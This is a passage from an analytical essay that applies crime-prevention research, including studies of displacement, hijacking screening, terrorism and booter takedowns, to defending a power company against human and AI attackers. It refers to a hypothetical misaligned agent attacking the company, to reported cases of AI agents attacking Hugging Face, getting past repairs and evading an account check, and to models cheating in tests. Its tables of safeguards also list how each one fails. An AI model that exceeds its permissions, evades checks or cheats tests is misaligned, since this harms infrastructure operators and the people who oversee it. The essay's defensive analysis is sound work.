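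But the equality between displacement and diffusion comes entirely from the first row. In the 300 checks for something other than movement to another place, researchers saw displacement 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. Changes of method matter most for a determined attacker, and evaluators looked for them only 49 times. The review therefore provides much stronger evidence that burglars don't usually move to the next street than that they don't find another way in.

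The percentages are also shares of checks, not of crimes, so a 26 percent rate of displacement doesn't mean that 26 percent of prevented crimes happened elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a low standard of proof for either. A rise in burglary in a neighboring area may be a coincidence, and a study with few burglaries can easily miss a real change.

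Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 studies of areas larger than hot spots and found displacement uncommon there too. In Britain's New Deal for Communities, a program for deprived neighborhoods, researchers examined 383 surrounding zones and saw diffusion in 23 percent of them and displacement in 2 percent. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* also concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement. It identified 28 studies in which crime had moved to another place, half of them involving surveillance, mainly police patrols. Offenders who thought patrols were temporary sometimes waited for them to end, whereas a lock gives them no such reason to wait. However, the list may include many patrol studies only because researchers often evaluate patrols.

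All these studies can miss crime that shifts to places or offenses they don't measure. An offender may go to another city whose police don't share their data, or switch from burglary to internet fraud, which victims often don't report and a burglary study wouldn't count. The gas and immobilizer studies are more convincing on this point because they used national records. A suicide by another method still appeared in the death statistics, and a car theft appeared in the Dutch records wherever in the country it happened.

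The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects displacement to depend on how motivated offenders are, whether they know of other places and methods, and whether suitable targets are nearby. A casual shoplifter won't cross town because the local supermarket has improved its security, but a career criminal may well learn a new technique. Most evaluations average over both kinds of offender. Since casual offenders are common, average displacement can be low even if the few offenders who do the most harm often switch to other places or methods.

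### Symptoms and causes

Displacement studies suggest that much of the crime situational measures prevent does not reappear elsewhere. When police closed streets and patrolled heavily in one London prostitution market, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had sold sex because it was an easy way to earn money, and gave it up when it became harder. Critics object that situational prevention treats symptoms. They argue that locks and cameras don't remove a drive to offend that comes from poverty, addiction or a violent childhood, and that people with this drive will offend somewhere else. The displacement studies are the best reply to the second claim.

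The first half of the objection is correct but less damaging than it sounds. Changing the gas supply did not relieve the despair of people who would have used gas to kill themselves, and it is no substitute for treating depression, but it saved many lives. A government can fund both treatment and barriers, so the question is how to divide the budget. Evaluations of locks can't settle that without a measure of what the same money would achieve through drug treatment or schools.

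Another complaint is that this approach makes victims pay for other people's crimes. Homeowners buy locks, drivers buy car alarms, and people who can't afford them become the easiest targets. Tseloni and colleagues note that poorer households are less able to pay for security and that tenants need their landlord's cooperation to install it. Loughborough University's *Research reveals the best way to burglar-proof your home* adds that burglars particularly target social housing, which has significantly less security than owner-occupied homes. The immobilizer rule, though successful, probably had this effect for a while too, since thefts of older cars rose and their owners were presumably poorer on average than buyers of new cars.

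Defenders reply that victims don't have to protect themselves. Van Ours and Vollaard argue that people are bad at preparing for rare losses. The average American household suffers a car theft about once in 170 years, and many people take precautions only after something has happened to them. A rule that makes manufacturers or builders include security protects everyone who buys the product, including those who would never have thought about it. Buyers presumably still pay slightly more, but an extra 50 euros on a new car is a much smaller burden than having to choose and fit a device themselves.

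This reply works only where governments put the duty on someone other than the victim, which they often haven't done. When Tseloni and colleagues wrote, the United Kingdom required fire alarms in rented homes but had no equivalent rule for locks, so the law did little to protect a tenant whose landlord refused to fit them.

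## Evidence from terrorism, mass shootings and cybercrime

Locks and immobilizers work best against people who aren't trying very hard. Both attackers in the power company examples would try harder. The extortionist might plan for months, and the misaligned agent might try one route after another without tiring. They are more like terrorists and professional hackers than joyriders, although researchers know less about terrorists and hackers and rarely have data on them as good as the Dutch car records.

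Terrorism also comes closer to catastrophe in scale, but most attacks are small. Marchment, Clemmow and Gill (2025) cite a count of 3,350 attacks and 8,352 deaths in 2023, or about 2.5 deaths per attack, in *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets*. The hijackings of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. Enders and Sandler (2005) report in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* that no earlier terrorist attack had killed more than 500. Most of the evidence about stopping terrorists therefore comes from attacks far smaller than a catastrophe.

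### Hijackings before and after metal detectors

Hijackers tried to seize flights from American airports 39 times in 1969 but only twice in 1973. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) examines the measures governments introduced during this period. Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go, made hijacking a crime in October 1970. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered tighter screening in January 1972. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. In February the FAA required police at every passenger checkpoint, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers.

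Dugan and colleagues used a hazard model, which estimates how a change in circumstances affects the rate at which the next event arrives. They treated the measures of early 1973 as a single package because the dates were too close together to separate. Their coefficients imply these changes in the rate of new attempts:

| Hijackings | Number studied | Change after February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| From American airports | 265 | 80% lower |
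| From other countries | 556 | 48% lower |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | 62% lower |
| Without a terrorist motive | 700 | 63% lower |
| With a terrorist motive | 123 | 47% lower (not statistically significant) |

Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures reduced ordinary hijackings and had no impact on terrorist ones, but there were too few terrorist hijackings to support the second claim. The true effect on them could be anywhere from a 76 percent fall to a 17 percent rise, and the gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap only weakly supports the idea that terrorists respond less. Terrorists may well be harder to deter, but these data don't show whether they are.

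The count of attempts is also incomplete, because the FAA's records include only hijackers who got past the airport's security gates. A man whom police arrested at the metal detector with a pistol in his bag would not appear. Some of the fall in recorded attempts may therefore reflect interception rather than deterrence. Punishment was also changing, and Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (1978), reports that sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. He estimated that without mandatory screening and the higher risk of capture, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, when only 11 took place.

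Making hijackings fail may also have prevented imitations. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts came sooner after a run of successful hijackings, but not after a run of attempts when successes and failures were counted together. Holden had earlier estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two further attempts on average.

The chance that a hijacking from an American airport succeeded fell from 30 percent to 5 percent. A hijacking counted as a success if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and escaped immediate arrest or death, so all four hijackings of September 11 were failures. This definition suits an offender who wants to get away, as did the American policy of offering no physical resistance to hijackers bound for Cuba. That policy protects passengers only if the hijacker wants to land safely. A guardian-side measure can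 therefore depend on an assumption about motive that nobody notices until an attacker has a different motive.

### Fewer hijackings and more attacks of other kinds

A terrorist group that can't get a gun onto a plane can kidnap a diplomat instead. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for this kind of displacement, which economists call substitution. They modeled quarterly counts of several types of international attack from 1968 to 1988, with each count depending on recent counts of the others, and estimated how each changed when a new policy began.

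Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying embassies eventually reduced sieges but increased assassinations. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses, which switch to a substitute when something they use gets more expensive.

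Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) wrote the main review of this research, *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. They searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven usable evaluations, which contained 86 findings. They averaged the findings for each type of counter-terrorism measure.

| Measure | Attacks counted | Average change per period, usually three months | Statistically significant? |
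|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Hijackings | 6.3 fewer | Yes |
| Airport screening | Other attacks | 6.8 more | Yes |
| Airport screening | Both together | 1.0 fewer | No |
| Protection of embassies and diplomats | All types studied | 0.5 fewer | No |
| US raid on Libya in 1986 | All types studied, short run | 15.3 more | Yes |

The averages in the first two rows don't show that every hijacking prevented became some other attack, and Lum and colleagues warn that they are only illustrative. Four of the five studies of airport screening are by Enders, Sandler or their colleague Cauley and use much the same list of incidents, so the averages count many attacks more than once. A kidnapping that ended in a death could also appear both as a hostage-taking and as a fatal attack. The studies compare one period with another and have no comparison group of countries without screening, so anything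 else that increased kidnappings after 1973 would look like displacement.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime prevention programs, nevertheless calls airport screening "Promising", because its rating covers only hijackings. That is reasonable for airport managers, who are responsible for planes, but a government also has to consider other attacks, such as kidnappings of diplomats.

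Both results make sense if hijackers differed in what they wanted. Dugan and colleagues counted only five terrorist hijackings from American airports up to 1985. In most of the others, the hijackers wanted passage to Cuba, money or something else that an assassination could not have provided, so many probably gave up. Groups that wanted publicity for a cause could get it in several ways. On this reasoning, the extortionist might turn to a water company if he couldn't get into the grid, since any victim able to pay would do. The misaligned agent wants electricity for its computation, so it might look for another supply of power or another company's computers.

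The table's last row suggests that measures aimed at the actor can backfire. The raid on Libya was meant to punish and deter, but attacks rose in the short run. In situational prevention terms, the raid was a provocation. A UN resolution against hijacking had no detectable effect by itself, while one that coincided with metal detectors did, which suggests that the detectors were responsible.

### Security at home and deadlier attacks abroad

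Better security does not always displace attackers to another target. In their 2005 paper, Enders and Sandler describe terrorists as weighing the expected benefit of each target against the cost of attacking it. If two targets offer the same benefit, extra security at one sends the terrorists to the other. But if they value one target highly enough, they may attack it anyway, and its strong defenses may even add to its appeal.

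After September 11, many people expected better security in rich countries to push attacks into poor ones. Enders and Sandler found no general shift from rich to poor countries in data up to 2003, except for attacks that killed or injured Americans. They did find a shift from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially in attacks on American targets. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) used a different database and found no evidence that American security measures had moved attacks onto American targets abroad.

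In such studies, the effects of security are hard to separate from the effects of war. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, which put many more Americans within reach of people who wanted to attack them. Attacks might have moved to those countries even if security at American airports had not changed.

A later study by the same three criminologists took more account of this. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, reports that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose after September 2001. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was smaller, at 18 percent, but still statistically significant. Attacks on other countries' targets showed no such change. The researchers attribute the rise to American counterterrorism measures. This is plausible, but those measures include much more than physical security,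 and the wars may have made groups more willing to kill Americans.

Evidence on whether protected targets draw deadlier attacks is mixed. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) describes a study by Hsu and McDowall of attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001. They expected that attackers might use more force to overcome better defenses, but found that attacks on these targets had not become deadlier. However, they counted any attack with at least one casualty as a "casualty attack", so a shooting that wounded one guard had the same weight as a bombing that killed hundreds. This measure could miss a rise in casualties per attack, which is the change that matters for catastrophe.

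*Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* (University of Arkansas, 2020) summarizes Piazza's findings that terrorists use suicide attacks more often against well-protected targets, and that these attacks are more likely to succeed there. Guards deter attackers partly through the risk of being caught afterward, which an attacker who doesn't need to escape can ignore. Suicide attacks make up only about 3.4 percent of recorded attacks, so they would barely affect an average across all terrorism.

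The best evidence for using a barrier against terrorists comes from *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016), which examines the barrier that Israel began building in the West Bank in 2002 to stop suicide bombers. Israel built it in sections over several years, so the researchers could compare the timing and location of attacks with those of each new section. They found that suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths all decreased, "with little if any apparent displacement". They attribute this to the barrier together with the security activity around it, so the effect of the barrier alone is unknown. One of the researchers, Clarke, developed situational prevention, so an independent replication would be more persuasive.

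### What attackers notice

Statements by some terrorists suggest that they pay attention to guardians. Marchment and colleagues describe a man who was planning a bombing in California in 2019. He told an undercover agent that he had decided against a Jewish place of worship because the area had security cameras. He went on to plan an attack on a neo-Nazi rally, so the cameras may have protected one target without preventing an attack.

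Eric Rudolph, who bombed the Atlanta Olympics in 1996, scouted the park in the days before. Guards and police officers looked him over at the entrances and searched some bags. After sunset the crowds grew so large that the guards stopped searching, and Rudolph realized he could carry in a bomb. Someone surveying the park at noon would have found plenty of guardians, but Rudolph's success depended on security at its weakest, as Brown and Cox would have predicted from their model of a patient attacker.

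These stories show that some attackers adapt to security, but not how often security stops them. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2018), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed ten years of research and found "much support" for situational prevention, though they called for more research on the difference between displacement and adaptation. Marchment and colleagues are more cautious. They say no systematic review covers situational measures against terrorism, and that governments recommend gates and fences for crowded places without citing evidence that they work. Their paper is a plan for mapping the evidence and has no results yet.

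### Preventing a shooting and limiting its harm

Freilich, Chermak and Klein (2019) argue in *Investigating the Applicability of Situational Crime Prevention* that situational measures can both prevent attacks and save lives when an attack does occur. For example, if every classroom door in a school locks from the inside, a gunman who enters the building may find far fewer people to shoot.

In *Situational Crime Prevention as a Harm Mitigation Policy for Active Shooter Incidents*, Greene-Colozzi and Freilich (2024) tested the second claim on 555 sites of mass public shootings and other active shooter incidents. Sites with stronger situational measures overall had fewer casualties, even when the offender was highly motivated.

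Every site in the study had an incident, so we can't tell from the results whether the measures prevented any. A school where security deterred a gunman, for example, isn't in the data. A correlation between sites also doesn't prove that the measures saved lives, because an office with a guarded lobby and a crowded outdoor festival differ in many ways besides security. The measures could also look less useful than they are, if security deters half-hearted attackers and well-protected sites therefore face the more dangerous ones.

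Greene-Colozzi's dissertation, *Mitigating the Harm of Public Mass Shooting Incidents Through Situational Crime Prevention* (2022), found that prevention measures taken together reduced harm, but that protective building design had contradictory effects that depended on what the shooter and the victims did. For example, a locked door might keep a gunman out of one room and trap people in another. In her case studies, failures often came from people making mistakes with existing security procedures rather than from a lack of procedures. Hugging Face's existing safeguards failed in a similar way when its software detected an intrusion but paged nobody.

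Defenders can limit some kinds of damage more than others. Spare transformers could shorten a power outage from weeks to days, but no comparable measure will retrieve stolen instructions for making a pathogen once someone has published them.

### Guardians on a network

Researchers have mostly studied online guardians by asking people what protection they use and whether they have been victims of crime. Leukfeldt and Yar's study of six cybercrimes, with 9,161 respondents, separated technical guardianship, such as antivirus software, from personal guardianship, meaning how much people knew about computers and online risks. Technical guardianship had almost no relationship with victimization, while the results for personal guardianship varied by crime. Dzuba (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, reports Leukfeldt and Yar's conclusion that routine activity theory was neither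 clearly suitable nor clearly unsuitable for cybercrime, and cites a later review that also found inconsistent results.

Surveys like this probably underrate protective software, so the weak results are a reason to distrust the surveys as much as the software. Some people install the software only after an attack. It also works best against attacks that users never hear about and so can't report in a survey. And much of the protection online comes from email providers and banks, whose filters cover all customers, whether or not they are careful.

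Experiments avoid some of these problems. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to break into, some of which showed a warning banner once the intruder was inside. They ran the experiment twice, first with 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, then with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. The banner shortened intruders' visits but didn't make them leave at once or come back less often.

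Banners are one of the few measures researchers have tried on both human intruders and AI agents. The banner in Anthropic's replays worked well on Claude Opus 4.7, probably because the model had assumed it had permission. Most people who break into a computer already know they aren't welcome, so this result doesn't show that *a* is lower than *h* for banners in general. A model that knew it was trespassing might respond to the banner much as the human intruders did.

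Police have also tried to close the services that criminals rely on. "Booter" services let customers pay a few tens of dollars a month to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared police operations with five years of measurements of these attacks. Publicized court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single service reduced attacks only briefly. Broader action worked for longer. After a popular hacking forum shut its market for booters, attacks were lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018, an FBI operation that combined arrests with seizing 15 websites reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

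A ten-week respite is useful to a website but very short for a power company. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the FBI's operation using traffic from large network operators. They also found only a temporary reduction, and one of the services soon reopened at a new address. Police have to keep repeating takedowns because the demand and technical knowledge remain, whereas an immobilizer stays in a car for as long as anyone drives it.

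The customers of these services aren't a good model for a determined attacker either. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey in which Hyslip and Holt contacted 59,009 booter account holders and got at least partial answers from 821. Most were in their late teens or twenties. They rated their own skill from 1 to 10, most often choosing 10 and next most often 1. Edwards and colleagues found that research on cybercriminals in general relies heavily on students and low-level offenders, and that there is little evidence about technically sophisticated offenders. Spies and organized extortionists, whose behavior matters more for catastrophe, rarely answer surveys.

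### Crime prevention as an arms race

The criminologist Paul Ekblom argued in the late 1990s that prevention and crime evolve together. A manufacturer builds a stronger safe, and safe-breakers learn to drill it. The manufacturer then uses harder steel, and the safe-breakers turn to explosives. New technology can help either side, and an advantage lasts only until the other side catches up. Ekblom compared this with other evolutionary struggles, such as predators against prey or bacteria against antibiotics, and looked to them for tactics.

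One lesson is to avoid relying on a single design everywhere, because an attacker who learns to defeat it can defeat every product that uses it. Others are to build products that their makers can upgrade and to have designers think like offenders before a product goes on sale. Defenders can tolerate losing their advantage repeatedly as long as they replace each measure faster than offenders learn to beat it.

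On this account, evaluation results go out of date. Some thieves learned to beat the Dutch immobilizer after about ten years, while OpenAI's agents got past the company's repairs in about a day. These are single cases, and one involves a much simpler task, but they suggest that capable AI systems could greatly shorten the time it takes to get around a defense. Defenders can use AI too, so faster adaptation need not favor the attacker. But it does make a measure's average effect over ten years a poor guide to how well the measure will work next month.

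An arms race can also continue only if both sides survive each round. A carmaker can study stolen cars and improve the next model, but a society may not get to learn from a catastrophe. Its defenders therefore have to find weaknesses in some other way.

### What years without an attack can prove

Suppose the power company installs a new safeguard and suffers no catastrophic attack for ten years. Its managers will want to credit the safeguard. To see how little the ten years prove, suppose that attacks arrive independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then

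e^(−r × n)

A clean record is reasonably consistent with any yearly rate that would produce one at least 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives r × n ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

| Years without an attack | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | One every 2.7 years |
| 10 | One every 3.3 years |
| 30 | One every 10 years |
| 300 | One every 100 years |

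From 1992 to 1999, nobody hijacked a flight from an American airport. Someone who looked only at those eight years could not have ruled out a true rate as high as one hijacking every 2.7 years. The next attempt came in July 2000, when security staff or police caught a lone man before his plane left the ground in New York, and the one after that was the September 11 attacks.

Showing that a safeguard reduced the rate is even harder. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a safeguard had halved the number of attacks, researchers would need records of about 45 attacks before it and 23 after it, over periods of equal length. If a catastrophe would otherwise happen once a century, they would need about 4,500 years of records before the safeguard and as many after it.

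Combining data from many targets helps to estimate the rate of attacks if the targets are independent. Three hundred power companies that each go a year without an attack provide the same upper bound on the average rate as one company that goes 300 years without one. But if they all run the same control software, one flaw could expose them all, and a year without attacks would be much weaker evidence of a low rate. The estimate also assumes that the rate is constant, which is doubtful when AI systems improve every few months.

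Researchers therefore have to measure something more common than catastrophe. Lum and colleagues accepted evaluations of whether a measure could detect the means of an attack, such as anthrax spores in the mail. Researchers can find out how often a test recognizes anthrax without waiting for an attack. Lum and colleagues rejected a study that judged the assassination of political leaders by its effect on the stock market, because share prices are too indirect a measure of the number of attacks.

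Realistic tests are probably the best substitute. A power company could pay people to attack a copy of its control system, give AI agents the same task, and count how many get through. The same arithmetic applies, with tests in place of years. If 300 attempts all fail, the chance of success for attempts of that kind is probably below 1 percent. If the company also expects two serious attempts a year, it can expect less than one successful attack every 50 years. Establishing that from outcomes alone would take 150 years without a successful attack.

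Failed attacks and near misses also provide evidence, if somebody records them. The FAA's count of hijackings would be far more useful if it included the people police stopped at the checkpoint. Researchers can also time how long a security team takes to notice an intrusion, or measure how far attackers get before something stops them. To study harm reduction, engineers can deliberately cut the power to part of a network and time the recovery.

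These measures are useful only if they track the event that matters, and they may not. A metal detector that finds every gun in a test would still miss a hijacker's ceramic knife. Small intrusions may have different causes from catastrophic ones, so preventing many small intrusions may not prevent any catastrophic ones. Paid testers tend to stay within the rules of their contract and stop when it ends. The company would have to test the routes an attacker might switch to, as well as the one it has just blocked, and update the tests as attackers change their methods.

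## Which protective measures would work against both human and AI intent

A power company has to choose some protection before realistic tests are finished. It can sort its options by imagining three attackers: a hacker who uses no AI, an extortionist who directs an AI agent, and a misaligned agent that nobody told to attack. If the company can't predict which attacker it will face, it should prefer measures that work against all three.

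Measures that work against both human and AI intent usually control something every attacker needs, such as a software flaw, a working password or an account. The table lists six such measures, followed by two that mainly address one source of intent.

| Measure | How it works | Closest finding from ordinary crime (analogy) | Direct evidence from AI | Likely effect on a person / a person with AI / an AI alone | Main way it fails |
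|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws early | Closes a way in | Engine immobilizers cut Dutch car theft by about 40% | AI finds flaws in huge numbers, but few recorded fixes follow | Strong / strong / strong | People fix flaws more slowly than AI finds them |
| Screening DNA orders | Denies the attacker a material | Airport screening cut hijackings, but other attacks rose | None on outcomes | Strong / strong / strong | Some suppliers don't screen |
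| Short-lived, narrow credentials | A leaked password soon expires and opens little | Homes with locks have far fewer burglaries, partly because careful people buy locks | Agents and criminals have both used exposed credentials | Strong / moderate / moderate | Staff grant broad, lasting access for convenience |
| Identity checks for accounts | Makes accounts harder to get and easier to trace | Swedish identification rules greatly reduced check fraud | A phone check stopped one agent at one service | Moderate / moderate / strong | A real person can pass the check |
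| Independent approval | Nothing irreversible happens until someone else agrees | No close match | A software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code | Strong / strong / strong | Approvers get more requests than they can read |
| Alerts backed by power to stop | Cuts an attack short | Areas with monitored cameras had 15% less crime | OpenAI staff saw an alert quickly but took hours to stop the run | Moderate / moderate / moderate | The alert reaches someone who can't or won't act |
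| Account bans and prompt filters | Deny attackers the use of a model | Seizing attack-for-hire websites cut attacks by a third for ten weeks | Anthropic banned spies, but only after some break-ins | None / moderate / weak | The attacker uses a model that nobody supervises |
| Alignment training | Makes a model less inclined to cause harm | No close match | Some models never cheated in tests where others nearly always did | None / some / possibly strong | Nobody can confirm that it worked |

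The effect ratings are judgments, because nobody has measured how much any of these measures reduces each kind of attack. The findings from ordinary crime show that a similar mechanism has worked on people, which is a reason to try a measure on AI, but we can't use them to predict how large the effect will be.

### Fixing flaws before attackers find them

Once the power company installs a fix for a flaw in its software, no attacker can get in through that flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing to find and fix such flaws on a large scale. It gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in June,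 according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the situation on November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by AI | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
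| Listed, but duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Recorded as fixed | 217 |

Recorded fixes come to about 0.6 percent of the AI's findings, and about 4 percent of the valid findings that maintainers had received. The gap between findings and fixes is also growing. Anthropic added 11,813 findings and recorded 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis by the security company VulnCheck that Poireault reported on.

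These figures probably make the project look worse than it is. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the main public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, so the ledger seems incomplete. Many findings also turn out to be harmless. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had ruled on 25 of the project's reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six low severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings.

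VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 cataloged flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But nobody exploits a flaw that a maintainer fixes in time, so a successful project would also produce a low count. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but this means outsiders can't check most of the total.

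Fixing goes much faster when a company repairs its own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers have fewer resources, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software. The group that catalogs flaws for many of those projects stopped all security work from September 17 to October 6 so people could rest.

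This is a new form of the complaint that crime prevention puts the burden on victims. An AI company finds flaws cheaply, and volunteers have to sort the real ones from the false alarms in reports they never asked for. The Dutch immobilizer rule suggests a fairer arrangement, in which firms that sell products built on free code would pay for its repair. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists underfunded maintenance among the problems that governments should address. But it also proposes that governments require both developers and users, who are often the victims, to secure the systems they control.

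*Deviant Machines* separates responsibility for preventing harm from blame for it. On that view, a power company can have a duty to install a fix without being at fault for the flaw. This distinction helps decide who should act, but it doesn't settle who should pay.

A more capable attacker could also find flaws that today's models miss. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. In May, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Defenders will therefore have to search for flaws again with each new generation of models. Repaired flaws stay repaired, so this work accumulates, unlike account bans. But repairs protect only the companies that install them, and people can be slow to do so. Fewer than half of eligible Hyundai owners had installed a free anti-theft upgrade after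 almost two years.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who is buying. A supplier that recognizes a dangerous sequence can refuse the order without knowing whether a person or an AI system planned the attack. Customer checks would work better against an AI agent than against a malicious scientist, because the scientist may have a laboratory and an employer to vouch for them and the AI agent has neither.

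Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list what they want to achieve by 2030:

- More than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, screen both orders and customers.
- In realistic tests, 90 percent of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences.
- Legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily.
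- A bad actor can't easily tell which providers might let an order through.

Only the last goal relies on deterrence, so it may affect people and AI systems differently. Even if the industry meets the first goal, up to a fifth of companies might not screen fully. Attackers might turn to those companies, just as terrorists turned to other kinds of attack when airports began screening, so coverage matters as much as the quality of each company's checks.

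Most of the work left in late 2026 is political. The US government's new DNA screening policy covers only federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend it to everyone else and that the necessary text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusual support for a law from both parties and the industry. She also describes obstacles, including gridlock in Congress and the risk that the industry will shape the rules to suit itself.

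American law can't bind a supplier that does business only abroad. Hopkins suggests requiring foreign companies to screen if they want American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. She also recommends that government buyers purchase only from suppliers that screen, and that regulators keep the rules adaptable as the technology changes.

Regulators can measure detection directly by placing test orders and recording how many a supplier catches, just as airports test their staff with dummy weapons. They can't count the epidemics that screening prevented, and we can still judge only by analogy whether better detection would stop a determined attacker from causing a catastrophe.

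### Passwords that expire and open little

Both attacks on the power company began with a password that an engineer left in a public repository. If the password had expired that evening, or had let its holder only read meter data, neither the extortionist nor the misaligned agent could have used it to cut off the city's power. Ozer and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials with limited scope for the same reason. In their simulation, weak credentials were more closely associated with incidents than weak isolation was, though both results depend on numbers the researchers chose.

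How much an expiry date helps depends on how fast attackers search. Suppose a password leaks as soon as the engineer creates it, and that an attacker who hasn't yet found it is equally likely to do so in any given hour. Then

chance of finding it in time = 1 − e^(−lifetime / average search time)

| Password lasts | Search takes ten days on average | Search takes one hour on average |
|---|---|---|
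| 90 days | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 day | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 0.03% | 8% |

A password that expires after one day stops nine out of ten attackers who search for it slowly, but almost none who search quickly. A more capable actor can therefore outpace a fixed barrier, and the remedy is to shorten the password's lifetime as attackers get faster. An extortionist's AI agent can search as fast as a misaligned one, so expiry dates work about equally well against human and AI intent, though they work better against a hacker who has no AI.

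Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do, however fast the attacker is. A password that only gives access to read data can't be used to shut down a substation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company reduced "standing privileges", meaning access that remains available when nobody needs it, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

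The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. AI agents and criminals have both used exposed credentials in real attacks, and credentials with narrower permissions would presumably have obstructed some of those attacks, but no study has compared similar companies with broad and narrow permissions. Narrow permissions are also inconvenient. An engineer who has to request access six times a day will ask for broader ones, and a busy administrator may well grant them. The system that issues the temporary passwords needs protection too, because a fault there would weaken the security of everything that relies on it.

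### Checking who opens an account

Software registries and cloud companies are place managers, and many attackers need an account with one. A phone check kept one Claude model from registering at an email service, which is direct evidence that such checks can obstruct an agent. But the same model then opened its registry account with a disposable email address, and the case doesn't show how many attacks better checks would prevent.

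Unlike most of the measures in the table, identity checks should work best against an AI acting alone, because it has no face, passport or bank account of its own. The extortionist has all of these, though he may not want to use them because the police could trace him. If a misaligned agent persuades a person to register for it, the check gives no more protection than it would against that person.

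Cloud companies matter more as people download capable models. The developer of an open-weights model can't close a user's account, because the user doesn't need one. But the largest models need so much computing power that most people would have to rent it, and the cloud company could ask who the customer is and respond to reports of abuse. OpenAI's proposals for governments would place security duties on services that host and run AI models, as well as on the models' developers. These duties would restore some control over large models, but not over small ones running on a home computer.

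Identity checks have drawbacks even when they work. Some programmers publish free software anonymously for good reasons, such as living under a government that might punish them. A registry that collects passports becomes a target for thieves. Checks also give a few companies the power to decide who may publish code or rent computers, and a person they refuse by mistake may have nowhere to appeal. A registry could limit the harm by requiring proof of identity only for packages that thousands of other programs install, and a cloud company could require it only from customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

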